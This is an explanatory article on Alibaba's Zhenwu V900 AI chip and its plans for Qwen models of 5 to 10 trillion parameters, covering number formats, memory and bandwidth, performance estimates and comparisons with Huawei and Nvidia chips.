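# Alibaba's Zhenwu V900 chip and its plan for Qwen models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters

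## What Alibaba announced on 22 September 2026, and the terms needed to follow it

Alibaba Group is a Chinese technology company based in Hangzhou, best known for online shopping. It also runs a large cloud business, which rents out computing power over the internet. On 22 September 2026 its chief executive, Eddie Wu, opened the company's annual technology conference by presenting a new AI chip, the Zhenwu V900. He also announced a plan to train AI models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns, whose count is a rough measure of its size) and a target of more than 20 gigawatts of data centre capacity by 2032. The stated goal of the model work is artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that surpasses human intelligence.

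### The conference and the people

The event is called the Apsara Conference in English and the Yunqi Conference in Chinese. According to Yicai Global's *Alibaba CEO Says Machines Could Outthink Humans 1,000-Fold* (2026), it is an annual summit on cloud computing and AI that Alibaba Cloud hosts in Hangzhou with the local government, and the industry sees it as a bellwether. In 2026 it ran until 24 September. The organisers had moved the main forum from Yunqi Town to the larger Hangzhou International Expo Center, the newspaper 北京商报 reported in *云栖搭台 阿里AI等爆款* (2026). Wu spoke one day before China's leader, Xi Jinping, was due in Washington for a state visit expected to cover AI, Chan (2026) noted in *Alibaba says it built the 'most powerful AI chip in China'*.

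Alibaba Cloud, which hosted the conference, runs the group's data centres and sells access to them. T-Head (Pingtouge in Chinese), the group's chip design subsidiary, designs the Zhenwu AI chips, the Yitian server processors, and smaller chips for networking and storage. Qwen is both a family of AI models and the team that builds them. The team belongs to the Alibaba Token Hub, a business group that Alibaba formed in 2026, and Liu Dayiheng, who leads the work on Qwen's language models, gave the technical details at the conference, according to 网易's trade column *吴泳铭的机器智能预言和阿里的云栖时刻* (2026).

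Wu, whose Chinese name is Wu Yongming, has authority over all of these. A year earlier, Alibaba Group's *Alibaba Cloud’s Apsara Conference 2025* (2025) also listed him as chairman and chief executive of the company's cloud division.

### The announcements

The table is based on the press release *Alibaba Unveils Roadmap on Full-Stack AI Strategy*, distributed by Media OutReach Newswire (2026). The fifth row refers to AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out a task in many steps.

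| Announcement | In one line | Date Alibaba gave |
|---|---|---|
| Zhenwu V900 | An AI chip with, by Alibaba's account, three times the performance of the M890 of May 2026 | Mass production and sale in the first quarter of 2027 |
| Larger clusters | Up to 500,000 V900 chips in a single cluster | None beyond that of the chip |
| Larger Qwen models | Qwen 4 is in training; Qwen 4.5 and Qwen 5 are to reach 5 to 10 trillion parameters | None for Qwen 4.5 and Qwen 5 |
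| Data centres | More than 20 gigawatts of capacity worldwide | 2032 |
| Agent services | AgentCore, where businesses build and run agents, and Qwen Intelligence, an agent platform for phone makers | Launch at the conference |
| Server processors | Yitian 720 and Yitian 730, general-purpose processors for work with agents | 2027 |

Alibaba also updated its speech, translation and image models that day. Most of the hardware in the table was still to come, and 北京商报 joked that the chip and computing announcements were largely "futures", meaning goods offered for later delivery.

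### The terms

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for multiplying large tables of numbers, known as matrices. An ordinary processor has a relatively small number of versatile cores and suits work that involves many decisions, such as running a database. Multiplying a list of 1,000 numbers by a table of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns takes a million multiplications, none of which depends on the result of another. An accelerator has thousands of simple arithmetic units, so it can do many of these multiplications at once. Alibaba also calls accelerators "GPUs" and "cards", so a cluster of 500,000 cards has 500,000 accelerators.

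Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model might break "unhelpful" into "un", "help" and "ful". Most companies that offer models charge by the million tokens, which is why Alibaba uses the word so often when it talks about business.

A model's parameters are the numbers that determine what it does with the tokens it receives. The line y = ax + b has two parameters, a and b, and fitting the line to data means finding good values for them. Qwen3.8-Max, Alibaba's flagship at the time of the speech, has 2.4 trillion parameters, according to the Reuters report in Dunya News' *Alibaba plans AI model with 5 trillion to 10 trillion parameters* (2026).

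Training finds those values. The training software gives the model a passage such as "The capital of France is", compares the model's guess at the next token with the real one, then adjusts every parameter that took part in the guess to make "Paris" slightly more likely. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Inference, which Chan describes as the calculations a trained AI uses to deliver its responses, leaves the parameters fixed. The model computes one token, adds it to the text and runs again to get the next. Training and inference place different demands on hardware, because a training run occupies a huge number of chips with one job for weeks or months, while inference consists of many small jobs and grows with every customer.

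Most very large models now use a design called mixture of experts. Parts of the network consist of many parallel blocks, the "experts", and a small component, the router, picks a few of them for each token. The parameters used for a given token are called the active parameters. As a rule of thumb, inference takes about two arithmetic operations per active parameter per token. A hypothetical model with 1 trillion parameters, 40 billion of them active, would therefore need about 80 billion operations per token, while a model of the same size without experts would need about 2 trillion. All the experts must still be held in memory, because the next token may use any of them. A headline figure such as "10 trillion parameters" is therefore a fair guide to how much memory a model needs but a poor guide to how much computation each token takes.

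The memory a parameter takes up depends on its number format. Computers traditionally store such numbers in 32 bits, a format called FP32 (FP stands for floating point). AI work has moved to 16 bits, then 8, and now in some uses 4. Each step down halves the memory and lets a suitably built chip do more calculations per second, but reduces accuracy. Eight bits can distinguish 256 values and four bits only 16. The only positive values in the common version of FP4 are 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6.

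To make this usable for most purposes, a block of neighbouring numbers shares a scaling factor. Suppose a block contains 24, 31 and 49, and the shared factor is 8. Dividing by 8 gives 3, 3.875 and 6.125, which the chip rounds to 3, 4 and 6. Multiplying back gives 24, 32 and 48. A well-prepared model can often tolerate errors this small in inference. Training is more sensitive to them because it adds up very many tiny corrections, which rounding can erase.

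Memory capacity is how much data fits in the memory beside the processor. The invented model's 1 trillion parameters take up 4,000 gigabytes at 32 bits each, 1,000 at 8 bits and 500 at 4 bits. Each V900 has 216 gigabytes of memory, so holding the parameters would take 19, 5 or 3 chips, respectively. The model would need more memory for the text it is working on.

Memory bandwidth is how fast the processor can read that data, and it often limits inference more than arithmetic does. Consider a small model of 40 billion parameters, all active, at 8 bits. It occupies 40 gigabytes, and to write one token the chip has to read all 40. If the memory delivers 4,000 gigabytes per second, each reading takes a hundredth of a second, and a single user gets at most 100 tokens per second. Doubling the capacity would not speed this up at all; doubling the bandwidth would double it. (Operators get round the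 limit in part by serving many users with each reading.)

Inter-chip bandwidth, a third quantity, is how much data one accelerator can exchange with others per second. It matters because a model that spans five chips has to pass intermediate results among them at every step. Alibaba gives a figure of 1,200 gigabytes per second for the V900, which readers can easily mistake for the speed of its memory. That is twelve times the speed of one port in the data centre network that Alibaba Cloud presented at the same conference. Those ports run at 800 gigabits per second, or 100 gigabytes, since a byte is eight bits. CnTechPost's *Alibaba releases new AI chip, stepping up hardware race* (2026) puts the older M890's inter-chip bandwidth at 800 gigabytes per second, which is easy to confuse with the "800G" of a network port but is eight times as fast.

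The gap between these speeds is the reason for the supernode, a group of accelerators wired so closely that software can treat them as one machine with shared memory. A chip in a supernode can fetch data from a neighbour's memory by address, much as it does from its own, without packing the data into a message and sending it across a network. Alibaba's Panjiu AL128 server, released in May 2026, joins 128 M890 chips through a switch chip designed by T-Head, with a delay of under 150 billionths of a second between chips, according to 环球网. At 144 gigabytes per chip, the server has about 18,400 gigabytes of memory, of which Qwen3.8-Max would take up 2,400 at 8 bits per parameter.

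A cluster is larger than a supernode and less tightly connected. It consists of many servers or supernodes joined by an ordinary data centre network to work on one job. In training, each supernode might process its own share of the text, then all of them would pool their corrections to the parameters before starting the next round. The "supernode cluster" of 500,000 cards in Alibaba's release is therefore many supernodes working together, rather than one computer. *为了1000倍于人类的机器思考，阿里准备做这三件事* (李, 2026) gives the size of a V900 supernode as a thousand chips or more. At a thousand each, a full cluster would contain 500 supernodes.

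### Why one company builds chips, cloud and models

Wu called AI models, AI chips and AI cloud the three pillars of what he calls the machine-intelligence era, in which he expects machines to do far more thinking than people. He compared this to electrification. 澎湃新闻's *阿里CEO吴泳铭：计划训练5万亿至10万亿参数新模型，2032年阿里云数据中心规模将超20GW* (2026) reports that tokens are the electricity in this comparison and chips the generators. In 李's account, the cloud is the grid that carries tokens to wherever someone needs them. The models are the "brain". Wu added that around 1900, when electrical appliances were already entering homes, the whole world generated as much electricity in a year as it now uses in two hours; the power stations and the grid had to come first.

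This is a reasonable argument for building a lot of infrastructure, but it does little to show that one company should own all of it. Most companies that make turbines don't run grids, and that separation did not hold back electrification. Alibaba's arrangement needs a justification more specific to AI.

One such reason is that the parts work better when engineers design them for each other. Peddie (2026), in *Alibaba builds its own AI stack*, points out that Alibaba can tune its models, its networks and the software that runs on its chips as one system. For example, if the Qwen team knows which 4-bit formats the next chip will handle at full speed, it can train a model that works well in those formats. T-Head can also decide how to divide the chip between arithmetic and memory if it knows what the next model looks like. A company that buys its chips has to take what the supplier offers.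 Like Alibaba, Google has worked as a single system for years, with its own accelerators, cloud and Gemini models.

Supply is another reason, and probably the more pressing one for a Chinese company. US export controls keep Nvidia's most powerful chips out of China. Designing its own chips gives Alibaba an alternative, though it still depends on other companies to manufacture them.

Many new chips fail because nobody wants to write software for a processor with no users. Alibaba's cloud and models also solve this problem for T-Head by giving it users within its own group from the start. T-Head has outside customers too. In *Alibaba Unveils New AI Chip, Flagship Model, and Rebuilt Cloud Stack*, from May 2026, Alibaba Group reported more than 560,000 Zhenwu chips shipped and over 400 external customers. By September it reported more than 650 customers.

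It is less clear how far the three parts already depend on each other. Analysts told the Associated Press in September that training leading models in China often relies on Nvidia chips. According to 钛媒体's *吴泳铭：平头哥自研AI芯片加速放量，承载内外部模型训练、推理需求*, Wu said on an earnings call on 19 November that the Qwen team was already training its next generation of models on T-Head chips, and that Alibaba's own hardware would gradually take on the computing work of the group and its cloud customers. It is unclear from this statement whether T-Head chips do all or only some of the Qwen training.

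The approach also carries risks. Wang Chao, founder of the Chinese research firm Wenyuan, told 北京商报 that covering the whole chain makes extreme demands on a company's coordination, technical experience and ability to sell the results, and that the outcome remains quite uncertain. A company that buys its chips can switch suppliers when a better one appears, but if a T-Head chip is late or disappoints, the Qwen team and Alibaba Cloud's customers are affected immediately, and export controls leave them fewer alternatives.

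## The Zhenwu V900 chip: design and published figures

The V900 is the third AI chip named Zhenwu. Alibaba has published little about the chip beyond its memory capacity, its inter-chip bandwidth, the number formats it supports and a claim that it has three times the performance of its predecessor, the M890. Alibaba did not publish how many calculations the chip does per second, so it is hard to tell exactly what the claim of threefold performance means.

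### The Zhenwu line and its dates

T-Head launched the first chip of the line, the 810E, on 29 January 2026. TechNode (2026) reported that Alibaba Cloud was already running it in clusters of 10,000. Caixin Global (2026) identified the chip as the "PPU" that Chinese state television had shown in September 2025, and Digital Citizen's *Alibaba unveils Zhenwu M890 AI chip with 144GB HBM3* dates it to the second quarter of 2024. The M890 followed on 20 May 2026, along with a roadmap for two successors, the V900 and the J900.

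The table combines these reports with the roadmap in TrendForce's *Alibaba T-Head Unveils Zhenwu M890 With 3× Performance* and the V900 launch figures in Jessie Wu's *T-Head unveils Zhenwu V900 AI chip* (2026). HBM, or high-bandwidth memory, consists of memory chips stacked beside the processor.

| Chip | Presented | Memory | Inter-chip bandwidth | Claimed performance | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
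| 810E | January 2026 | 96 GB (HBM2e) | 700 GB/s | Comparable to Nvidia's H20 | In use before its launch |
| M890 | May 2026 | 144 GB (HBM3) | 800 GB/s | Three times the 810E | In use since 2026 |
| V900 | September 2026 | 216 GB (type not given) | 1,200 GB/s | Three times the M890 | Planned for the first quarter of 2027 |
| J900 | On the roadmap only | Not given | Not given | Higher, with no figure | Planned for the third quarter of 2028 |

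Memory grows by half from each chip to the next. Inter-chip bandwidth rose by only a seventh from the 810E to the M890, but by half from the M890 to the V900.

The May roadmap included the V900's figures for memory, bandwidth and performance, which were design targets at the time. T-Head repeated them unchanged in September. In May T-Head planned the chip for the third quarter of 2027, but in September Alibaba promised mass production and sale in the first quarter of that year.

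Gao Hui, a vice president of T-Head, explained the change by saying that customers could not wait. The chip industry outlet 集微, in an article on 网易, also quoted Lu Shenghua, a senior director for T-Head's software ecosystem, who said that T-Head was testing sample chips and preparing the software for them. Lu said it normally takes about a year to get from a fully tested chip to working servers in racks. A year from September 2026 is the third quarter of 2027, the date on the old roadmap. To meet the new date, Alibaba has to finish the remaining work in about six months, which Lu said was possible because of the engineering strength of Alibaba Cloud's server team. 理財周刊's *阿里自封「真武V900」中國最強AI晶片！一場提前兩季的量產豪賭* (2026) calls the new date a gamble driven by anxiety over China's shortage of computing power.

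Alibaba has so far kept to its plan to start mass production in the first quarter of 2027. Alibaba Cloud repeated that date on 19 November, according to 凤凰网's *阿里云真武V900芯片明年一季度量产，AI超节点集群可扩至50万卡* (2026). In its financial results that day, Alibaba gave the same quarter for the V900's supernode, according to 程 (2026), *连续13个季度三位数增长，阿里AI商业化进入收获期*. On 26 November, EconoTimes' *Alibaba Plans Zhenwu V900 Chip Mass Production in First Quarter of 2027* still listed production, release and the supernode as future milestones. The M890 was much further along when Alibaba presented it. Less than three months later, on 12 August, cloud customers could rent it in groups of 64, according to 钟 (2026), *阿里云灵骏真武 M890 超节点实例正式上线，64 卡可承载十万亿参数大模型*.

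The roadmap also doesn't quite match Alibaba's promise of a new Zhenwu chip every year, which CnTechPost reported in May. If the V900 arrives in early 2027 and the J900 arrives as scheduled in the third quarter of 2028, they will be about 18 months apart.

### Inside the chip

T-Head attributes the V900's performance to a "parallel computing architecture" of its own design. "PPU" stands for parallel processing unit. The general principle of parallel computing is well known, but Peddie notes that Alibaba has not disclosed enough about the architecture for a direct comparison with Nvidia's chips.

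Suppose a model multiplies two tables of 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns. The result has about a million entries, each a sum of 1,024 products. The software divides the result into square tiles, for example 64 tiles of 128 by 128 entries, and assigns them to the chip's cores. Each core fetches the rows and columns it needs, stores them in its own small, fast memory and calculates its tile. When one group of calculations is waiting for data, the core switches to another that is ready.

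In each core, a tensor unit performs most of the calculations. This circuit multiplies whole blocks of numbers with one instruction, whereas an ordinary arithmetic unit would need a separate instruction for each multiplication. Multiplying two 4-by-4 blocks takes 64 multiplications but only 32 input numbers, because the tensor unit fetches each number once and uses it four times.

The earlier PPU chips evidently have such units too. Alibaba Cloud's *SDK release note* for the PPU's programming tools mentions an "FP32 tensor core" and warns that matrix multiplications on it could, in rare cases, give wrong results until the next update. It also lists support for tools from several versions of CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, so T-Head seems to want programs written for Nvidia's chips to run on the PPU with few changes.

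T-Head reworked the V900's tensor unit to make its FP8 and FP4 instructions more precise, according to the company's specification sheet, as relayed by The Register and then by ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba says its new Zhenwu V900 is China’s most powerful AI chip* (2026). Neither the mechanism nor the size of the improvement is clear. A 4-bit number has a fixed precision, so any gain must come from what the unit does between reading its inputs and writing out the result. One likely place is the running total. If a unit kept its total in FP4, adding 0.5 to a total of 4 would never increase it, because 4.5 rounds back to 4. Designers therefore keep the total in a wider format, and the width of that format affects the accuracy of the final sum.

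The chip supports all formats from FP32 to FP4 "natively", meaning its circuits calculate in them directly. A chip without native FP4 can still save memory by storing a model in 4 bits, but it has to convert each number to a wider format before multiplying, so it does no less arithmetic.

A chip for both training and inference needs the whole range of number formats. In training, much of the multiplication can run in 8 or 16 bits, but the main copy of the parameters usually needs 32. For example, if a training step adds 0.0001 to a parameter of 1, the change is lost in BF16, a common 16-bit format, because the next number above 1 is about 1.008. FP32 can record the change.

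The M890 already supported FP8 and FP4, although 理財周刊 presents them as formats that T-Head has now added. TMTPost's *Alibaba's T-Head Unveils Zhenwu M890 AI Chip for Agentic Workloads* (2026) reported in May that the M890 had native support from FP32 to FP4. According to ChinaTechNews, the V900 adds the reworked tensor unit and a wider choice of scaling factors and block sizes for the MXFP8 and MXFP4 formats.

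### How MXFP4 stores a number in 4.25 bits

An FP4 number has one bit for the sign, two for the exponent and one for the fraction. NVIDIA's *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* describes the format as a codebook of 15 values, the largest of which is 6.

In MXFP4, each block of 32 neighbouring 4-bit numbers shares one 8-bit scaling factor, so a block takes up 32 × 4 + 8 = 136 bits, or 4.25 bits per number. The factor is always a power of two. A simple way to choose it is to take the largest power of two that does not exceed the block's largest absolute value and divide it by 4, the largest power of two that FP4 can represent.

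Suppose the largest number in a block is 0.30. The largest power of two no greater than 0.30 is 0.25, and a quarter of that is 0.0625. The table shows four of the block's 32 numbers.

| Original | Divided by 0.0625 | Nearest FP4 value | Restored | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 4.80 | 4 | 0.250 | 17% |
| −0.11 | −1.76 | −2 | −0.125 | 14% |
| 0.07 | 1.12 | 1 | 0.0625 | 11% |
| 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.5 | 0.03125 | 56% |

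These errors are large for single numbers, but a model can often still work well because each result is a sum of thousands of products, in which positive and negative errors partly cancel, and because the largest percentage errors tend to fall on the smallest numbers, which contribute least.

Some of the error comes from restricting the factor to powers of two. With a factor of 0.05, the number 0.30 would map exactly to 6, the largest FP4 value, and the four restored values would be 0.30, −0.10, 0.075 and 0.025, all closer to the originals. But 0.05 is not a power of two, so MXFP4 cannot use it. *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Inference* (2026) identifies this restriction as a weakness of MXFP4 because it often leaves part of the FP4 range unused. Nvidia's variant, NVFP4, stores the factor as a low-precision floating-point number, so it can get close to 0.05.

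Block size also matters. If the block above also contained a 6.0, the factor would be 1, so 0.30 would become 0.5 and the other three numbers would become zero. According to NVIDIA, NVFP4 uses blocks of 16 numbers instead of 32, so one outlier can reduce the precision of at most 15 other numbers instead of 31. The drawback is that NVFP4 needs 4.5 bits per number and a second scaling factor for the whole table, because the 8-bit factor covers too narrow a range on its own.

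The V900's extra scaling formats and block sizes presumably let programmers make some of these choices, for example by using small blocks where a model has many outliers and large ones elsewhere. It is unclear which combinations T-Head supports, or whether all of them run at full speed.

The same idea helps with 8-bit training. Conventional FP8 uses one scaling factor for an entire table, which may hold millions of numbers of very different sizes. According to NVIDIA, developers therefore often have to use a version of FP8 with a wider range but fewer digits, especially for gradients, the values used to calculate corrections during training. MXFP8 has a scaling factor for every 32 numbers, so it can usually keep the extra digits.

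At 4.25 bits each, the 2.4 trillion parameters of Qwen3.8-Max take up 1,275 gigabytes. The parameters alone would fill the memory of six V900s or nine M890s. Engineers often keep the most sensitive parts of a model in 8 or 16 bits, so the actual size would be somewhat larger.

### What "three times the performance" measures

*平头哥发布新一代AI芯片真武V900，明春上市* (赵, 2026) gives the claim as single-chip performance. Lu called the usual launch figures "static performance" and compared them to a character's combat rating in a video game. Lu said users instead notice how much faster a real application runs from start to finish and what that speed costs them. On that measure, a chip that is three times as fast but costs three times as much to own is not better value.

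So the figure most likely refers to peak arithmetic, the number of operations per second when every unit is busy. Alibaba has not published that number for the V900, or the precision at which it made the comparison. A day after the launch, Downing (2026), in *Alibaba unveils Zhenwu V900 AI accelerator*, noted that even a theoretical figure "remains elusive". 理財周刊 lists memory bandwidth, power draw, manufacturing process and foundry as also undisclosed. The statements of 19 November, as reported, did not give any of these details.

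The M890's speed gives a rough estimate for the V900. Peddie put the M890 at 0.6 petaFLOPS in FP16, or 600 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. If the threefold gain holds at FP16, the V900 would reach about 1.8 petaFLOPS. Chips often double their speed when the number of bits halves, which would give the V900 about 3.6 petaFLOPS in FP8 and 7.2 in FP4.

These estimates could easily be too high by a factor of two. Suppose the M890 handles FP4 no faster than FP8, at 1.2 petaFLOPS, and T-Head compared the two chips in FP4. The V900 would then reach 3.6 petaFLOPS in FP4, half the earlier estimate, and 1.8 in FP8, only 1.5 times the M890. "Three times the performance" would hold only for customers who run their models in FP4. The base figure of 0.6 petaFLOPS is also uncertain. Some chipmakers quote speeds that assume the chip can skip half of the numbers because they are zero, which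 doubles the result, and it is not clear whether the 0.6 includes this.

Alibaba's claim of a threefold gain for the M890 over the 810E had a different basis. According to 钟, it applied to training in fields such as autonomous driving and robotics, so it was based on actual workloads. Multiplying the two claims therefore does not show that the V900 is nine times as fast as the 810E.

Power draw and memory bandwidth matter as much to a buyer as peak arithmetic speed. A data centre has a fixed supply of electricity, so if a V900 draws twice the power of an M890, the operator can run only half as many, and the site's total performance rises to 1.5 times its previous level instead of three times. Memory bandwidth often limits how fast a model generates text for a single user. In that case, if bandwidth rose by 50%, as memory capacity did, text would arrive only 1.5 times as fast, even if the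 chip did arithmetic three times as fast.

Software can also improve performance more than a new chip does. In a test that TrendForce described in May, Alibaba's model Qwen3.7-Max spent about 35 hours improving the code of an inference task on the M890, and made it ten times as fast on average as the reference version. That is a larger gain than T-Head claims for a new generation of chip, though it depends as much on how well the reference version was optimized as on the model.

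### From a faster chip to a faster job

Even if the V900 does arithmetic three times as fast, a job spread over many chips will usually speed up by less than that, because the chips also spend time exchanging data, which is only 1.5 times as fast.

If a job takes 100 hours on M890s, with 60 hours spent on calculation and 40 on traffic between chips, then on the same number of V900s the calculation would take 60 ÷ 3 = 20 hours and the traffic 40 ÷ 1.5 = 26.7 hours. The total would be 46.7 hours, so the job would finish about 2.1 times as fast. Traffic would take up 57% of the time instead of 40%.

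The 60/40 split is an assumption, but it is roughly in line with a statement by Huawei, cited in 理財周刊, that communication takes more than 40% of training time in a conventional cluster of 100,000 chips. For other splits, the gain is 3 ÷ (2 − *f*), where *f* is the share of time that the M890 spends on calculation.

| Calculation on the M890 | Traffic on the M890 | Gain with the V900 |
|---|---|---|
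| 90% | 10% | 2.7 times |
| 80% | 20% | 2.5 times |
| 60% | 40% | 2.1 times |
| 40% | 60% | 1.9 times |

This simple model assumes that a chip can't calculate and communicate at the same time, but good software does both, sending one batch of results while computing the next. With perfect overlap, the M890s would need 60 hours, because all the traffic would finish during the calculation. The V900s would need 26.7 hours, because the traffic would take longer than the calculation. That would make the V900s 2.25 times as fast, still well short of three times.

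The gain shrinks if part of the traffic leaves the supernode. If 20 of the 40 hours are spent on the ordinary data centre network, and that network stays the same, the V900 job takes 20 + 13.3 + 20 = 53.3 hours and the gain falls to 1.9 times. Alibaba addresses this by building larger supernodes and a new network.

More memory, however, may reduce how often chips need to communicate, because each can hold a larger piece of the model, according to the article by 集微. It can also determine whether a model fits at all. Eight M890s have 1,152 gigabytes between them, too little for Qwen3.8-Max in MXFP4, while eight V900s have 1,728, enough to hold the model and leave about 450 gigabytes for users' text. The benefit is much smaller for a customer who already rents 64 M890s as one machine, because the model already fits in their combined 9,216 gigabytes.

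## The V900 compared with Nvidia and Huawei chips

*China's Alibaba unveils new powerful chip and ambitious AI model plans* (Chan, 2026) quotes Wu as calling the V900 the "most powerful AI chip in China today". The V900 is probably faster at arithmetic than the chips that Huawei, its main Chinese rival, was already selling. Nobody outside the two companies can yet tell whether it is also faster than the Huawei chip due in the same quarter. Wu's claim is false if Nvidia's best chips count.

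### What "in China" could mean

The narrowest reading covers only chips designed in China. Alibaba Cloud later used this wording itself when, on 19 November, it called the V900 the Chinese-developed AI chip with the strongest computing performance, according to 凤凰网. The day after the launch, 赵 had written more cautiously that it was a "leading" chip of that kind. This reading excludes Nvidia, so the V900's main competition is Huawei's Ascend line. Five days before Wu's speech, AP's *Huawei unveils new chip technologies* (2026) still described Huawei as ahead of other Chinese chip developers.

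If Wu meant chips sold in China, the V900 has to beat only the Nvidia chips that US export rules allow there. It should easily outperform the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia designed to comply with those rules, but the H200 would be much harder to beat.

If he meant chips in use in China, every Nvidia chip running in a Chinese data centre counts, however it got there. A single B300, Nvidia's fastest Blackwell chip, would refute the claim. The V900 would not qualify, because T-Head was still testing samples in September.

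The word "today" causes a similar problem. Nobody could buy a V900 when Wu spoke, so the claim can be true only if it covers announced chips. It would then also have to cover the Ascend 960DT, which Huawei had announced five days earlier for the same quarter as the V900.

### The published specifications

The table gives the makers' peak figures, mostly taken from secondary sources. The V900 figures come from T-Head's specification sheet, as reported by ChinaTechNews. The Ascend 950 figures come from Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025* and the research group Epoch AI. The main source for the 960 chips is 李 (2026), *刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场！韬定律立功性能翻倍，剑指英伟达*. Their inter-chip bandwidth, and what appears to be the 960PR's memory bandwidth, come from 理財周刊. The B300's FP4 rate and its two bandwidths come from Epoch AI, and the other Nvidia figures are the company's standard specifications. Empty cells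 mean the figure is unknown.

| Chip | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Inter-chip bandwidth (TB/s) | FP8 (petaFLOPS) | FP4 (petaFLOPS) | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba V900 | 216 | | 1.2 | | | Planned for Q1 2027 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 128 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 1 | 2 | Since Q1 2026 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 144 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1 | 2 | Planned for Q4 2026 |
| Huawei Ascend 960DT | Up to 288 | 9.6 | 2.2 | 2 | 4 | Planned for Q1 2027 |
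| Huawei Ascend 960PR | | 2.4 | 2.2 | | 8 | Planned for Q3 2027 |
| Nvidia H20 | 96 | 4.0 | 0.9 | 0.3 | Not supported | Since 2024 |
| Nvidia H200 | 141 | 4.8 | 0.9 | 2 | Not supported | Since 2024 |
| Nvidia B300 | 288 | 8.0 | 1.8 | 4.5 | 13.5 | On sale |

The table lacks the V900 figures that would settle how it compares with Nvidia's and Huawei's chips. 理財周刊 complains that Alibaba has disclosed the least about its chip while promoting it the most, and notes that no outside party has tested the V900.

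The V900's inter-chip bandwidth is 1.2 terabytes per second, but T-Head hasn't said whether that counts traffic in one direction or both. Huawei's 960 chips have 2.2 terabytes per second counting both directions, and Epoch AI puts their one-way figure at 1.1. 理財周刊 compares the 1.2 directly with the 2.2, which is valid only if T-Head's figure is also a two-way total. In that case, the V900 has a little over half the 960 chips' bandwidth. If 1.2 is the one-way speed, the V900 is slightly ahead. Companies usually quote the total, so Huawei's chips probably have more bandwidth.

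### What T-Head claimed for the M890, and a range for the V900

The V900's speed can only be estimated from the M890's, and reports differ on how fast the M890 is. In some reports it is three times as fast as Nvidia's H20, and in others it is three times as fast as T-Head's own 810E.

The M890's threefold gain over the 810E is better documented as T-Head's own claim than the comparison with the H20, because 钟 attributes the gain to official data. Mujtaba, in *Alibaba Targets NVIDIA’s Hopper With Zhenwu M890 AI Chip*, attributes both claims to Alibaba, the one about the H20 in the headline and the one about the previous generation in the text. Both could stem from a single claim, because the 810E is supposed to be about as fast as the H20. TrendForce reports this rough parity alongside the threefold gain, and together they would make the M890 three times as fast as the H20. The parity between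 the 810E and the H20 is weakly sourced, since TechNode's *Alibaba’s T-Head unveils self-developed AI chip Zhenwu 810E* (2026) attributes it to unnamed industry insiders.

Mujtaba also gives the M890 a speed of 0.6 petaFLOPS in FP16, and calls this comparable to Nvidia's older A100 and three times the H20. These claims conflict, because Nvidia's specifications list the A100 at 0.31 petaFLOPS in FP16 and the H20 at 0.15, which would make 0.6 about twice the A100 and four times the H20. The A100 reaches 0.62 only when it can skip zeros. If the M890's 0.6 also depends on skipping zeros, its ordinary speed is 0.3, which is comparable to the A100 but only twice the H20.

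The next table gives estimates for the V900 based on these possibilities. Except where noted in the last row, the estimates assume that the V900 is three times as fast as the M890 in every format and that halving the number of bits doubles the speed.

| Assumption about the M890 | V900 in FP8 (petaFLOPS) | V900 in FP4 (petaFLOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 petaFLOPS in FP16 | 3.6 | 7.2 |
| Three times the H20, or 0.44 in FP16 | 2.7 | 5.3 |
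| 0.3 in FP16 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| 0.3 in FP16 and no faster in FP4 than in FP8; the V900's threefold gain applies only to FP4 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

The V900 is faster than Huawei's 950 chips (1 petaFLOPS in FP8 and 2 in FP4) in the first three rows and slightly slower in the last, so Wu's claim is probably true of the Ascend chips already on sale. The V900 is faster than the 960DT (2 and 4 petaFLOPS) in the first two rows and slower in the others. The comparison with the H200 is equally uncertain, because the H200's FP8 speed is the same as the 960DT's. The B300 is almost twice as fast in FP4 as the highest estimate for the V900.

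If Alibaba's M890 is three times as fast as the H20, the headline of DIGITIMES's *Huawei's Ascend 950PR debuts with nearly 3x H20 performance* puts the 950PR roughly level with it. If the V900 is also three times as fast as the M890, and the 960DT is twice as fast as the 950 generation, then the V900 is about 1.5 times as fast as the 960DT. However, this estimate combines four multiples, and the companies may have measured each one on a different task and in a different number format.

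### Rivals due in 2027

The proper comparison for the V900 is Huawei's 960DT, because customers will compare the V900 with other chips on sale in early 2027. T-Head and Huawei both brought their chips forward to the first quarter of that year, Huawei by three quarters. The Ascend 950PR has been on the market since early 2026, so beating it in 2027 would show only that T-Head is less than a generation behind.

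The 960DT has up to a third more memory than the V900, and Huawei has published its memory bandwidth, 9.6 terabytes per second. At that rate, the chip could read a 40-gigabyte model 240 times a second, so a single user could get at most 240 tokens per second. The same limit can't be calculated for the V900 because Alibaba hasn't published its memory bandwidth.

Memory bandwidth can also change which chip is the better buy. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for the Ascend 950DT and $40,000 for the B300. At those prices, the B300 does 3.4 times as much FP4 arithmetic per dollar but offers the same memory bandwidth per dollar. Alibaba has given neither a price nor a memory bandwidth for the V900, so it's unclear whether the chip is good value for work limited by bandwidth.

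Wu's claim could also soon be out of date. Huawei plans to have the 960PR ready in the third quarter of 2027, with 8 petaFLOPS in FP4, more than the highest estimate for the V900. The "PR" chips specialise in reading a user's prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic but less memory bandwidth than writing the answer. Huawei had earlier planned 8 petaFLOPS for the Ascend 970, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined*, and Epoch AI dates that chip to late 2028. T-Head's next chip, the J900, is also due in 2028.

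Alibaba may have a short lead over Huawei in complete systems. It promises V900 supernodes for the first quarter of 2027. According to 李, Huawei's air-cooled 960 supernode is due in the second quarter and the liquid-cooled one in the third. *华为全联接大会：昇腾960超节点正式发布！新款AI芯片将提前9个月推出* (董, 2026) gives the third and fourth quarters instead.

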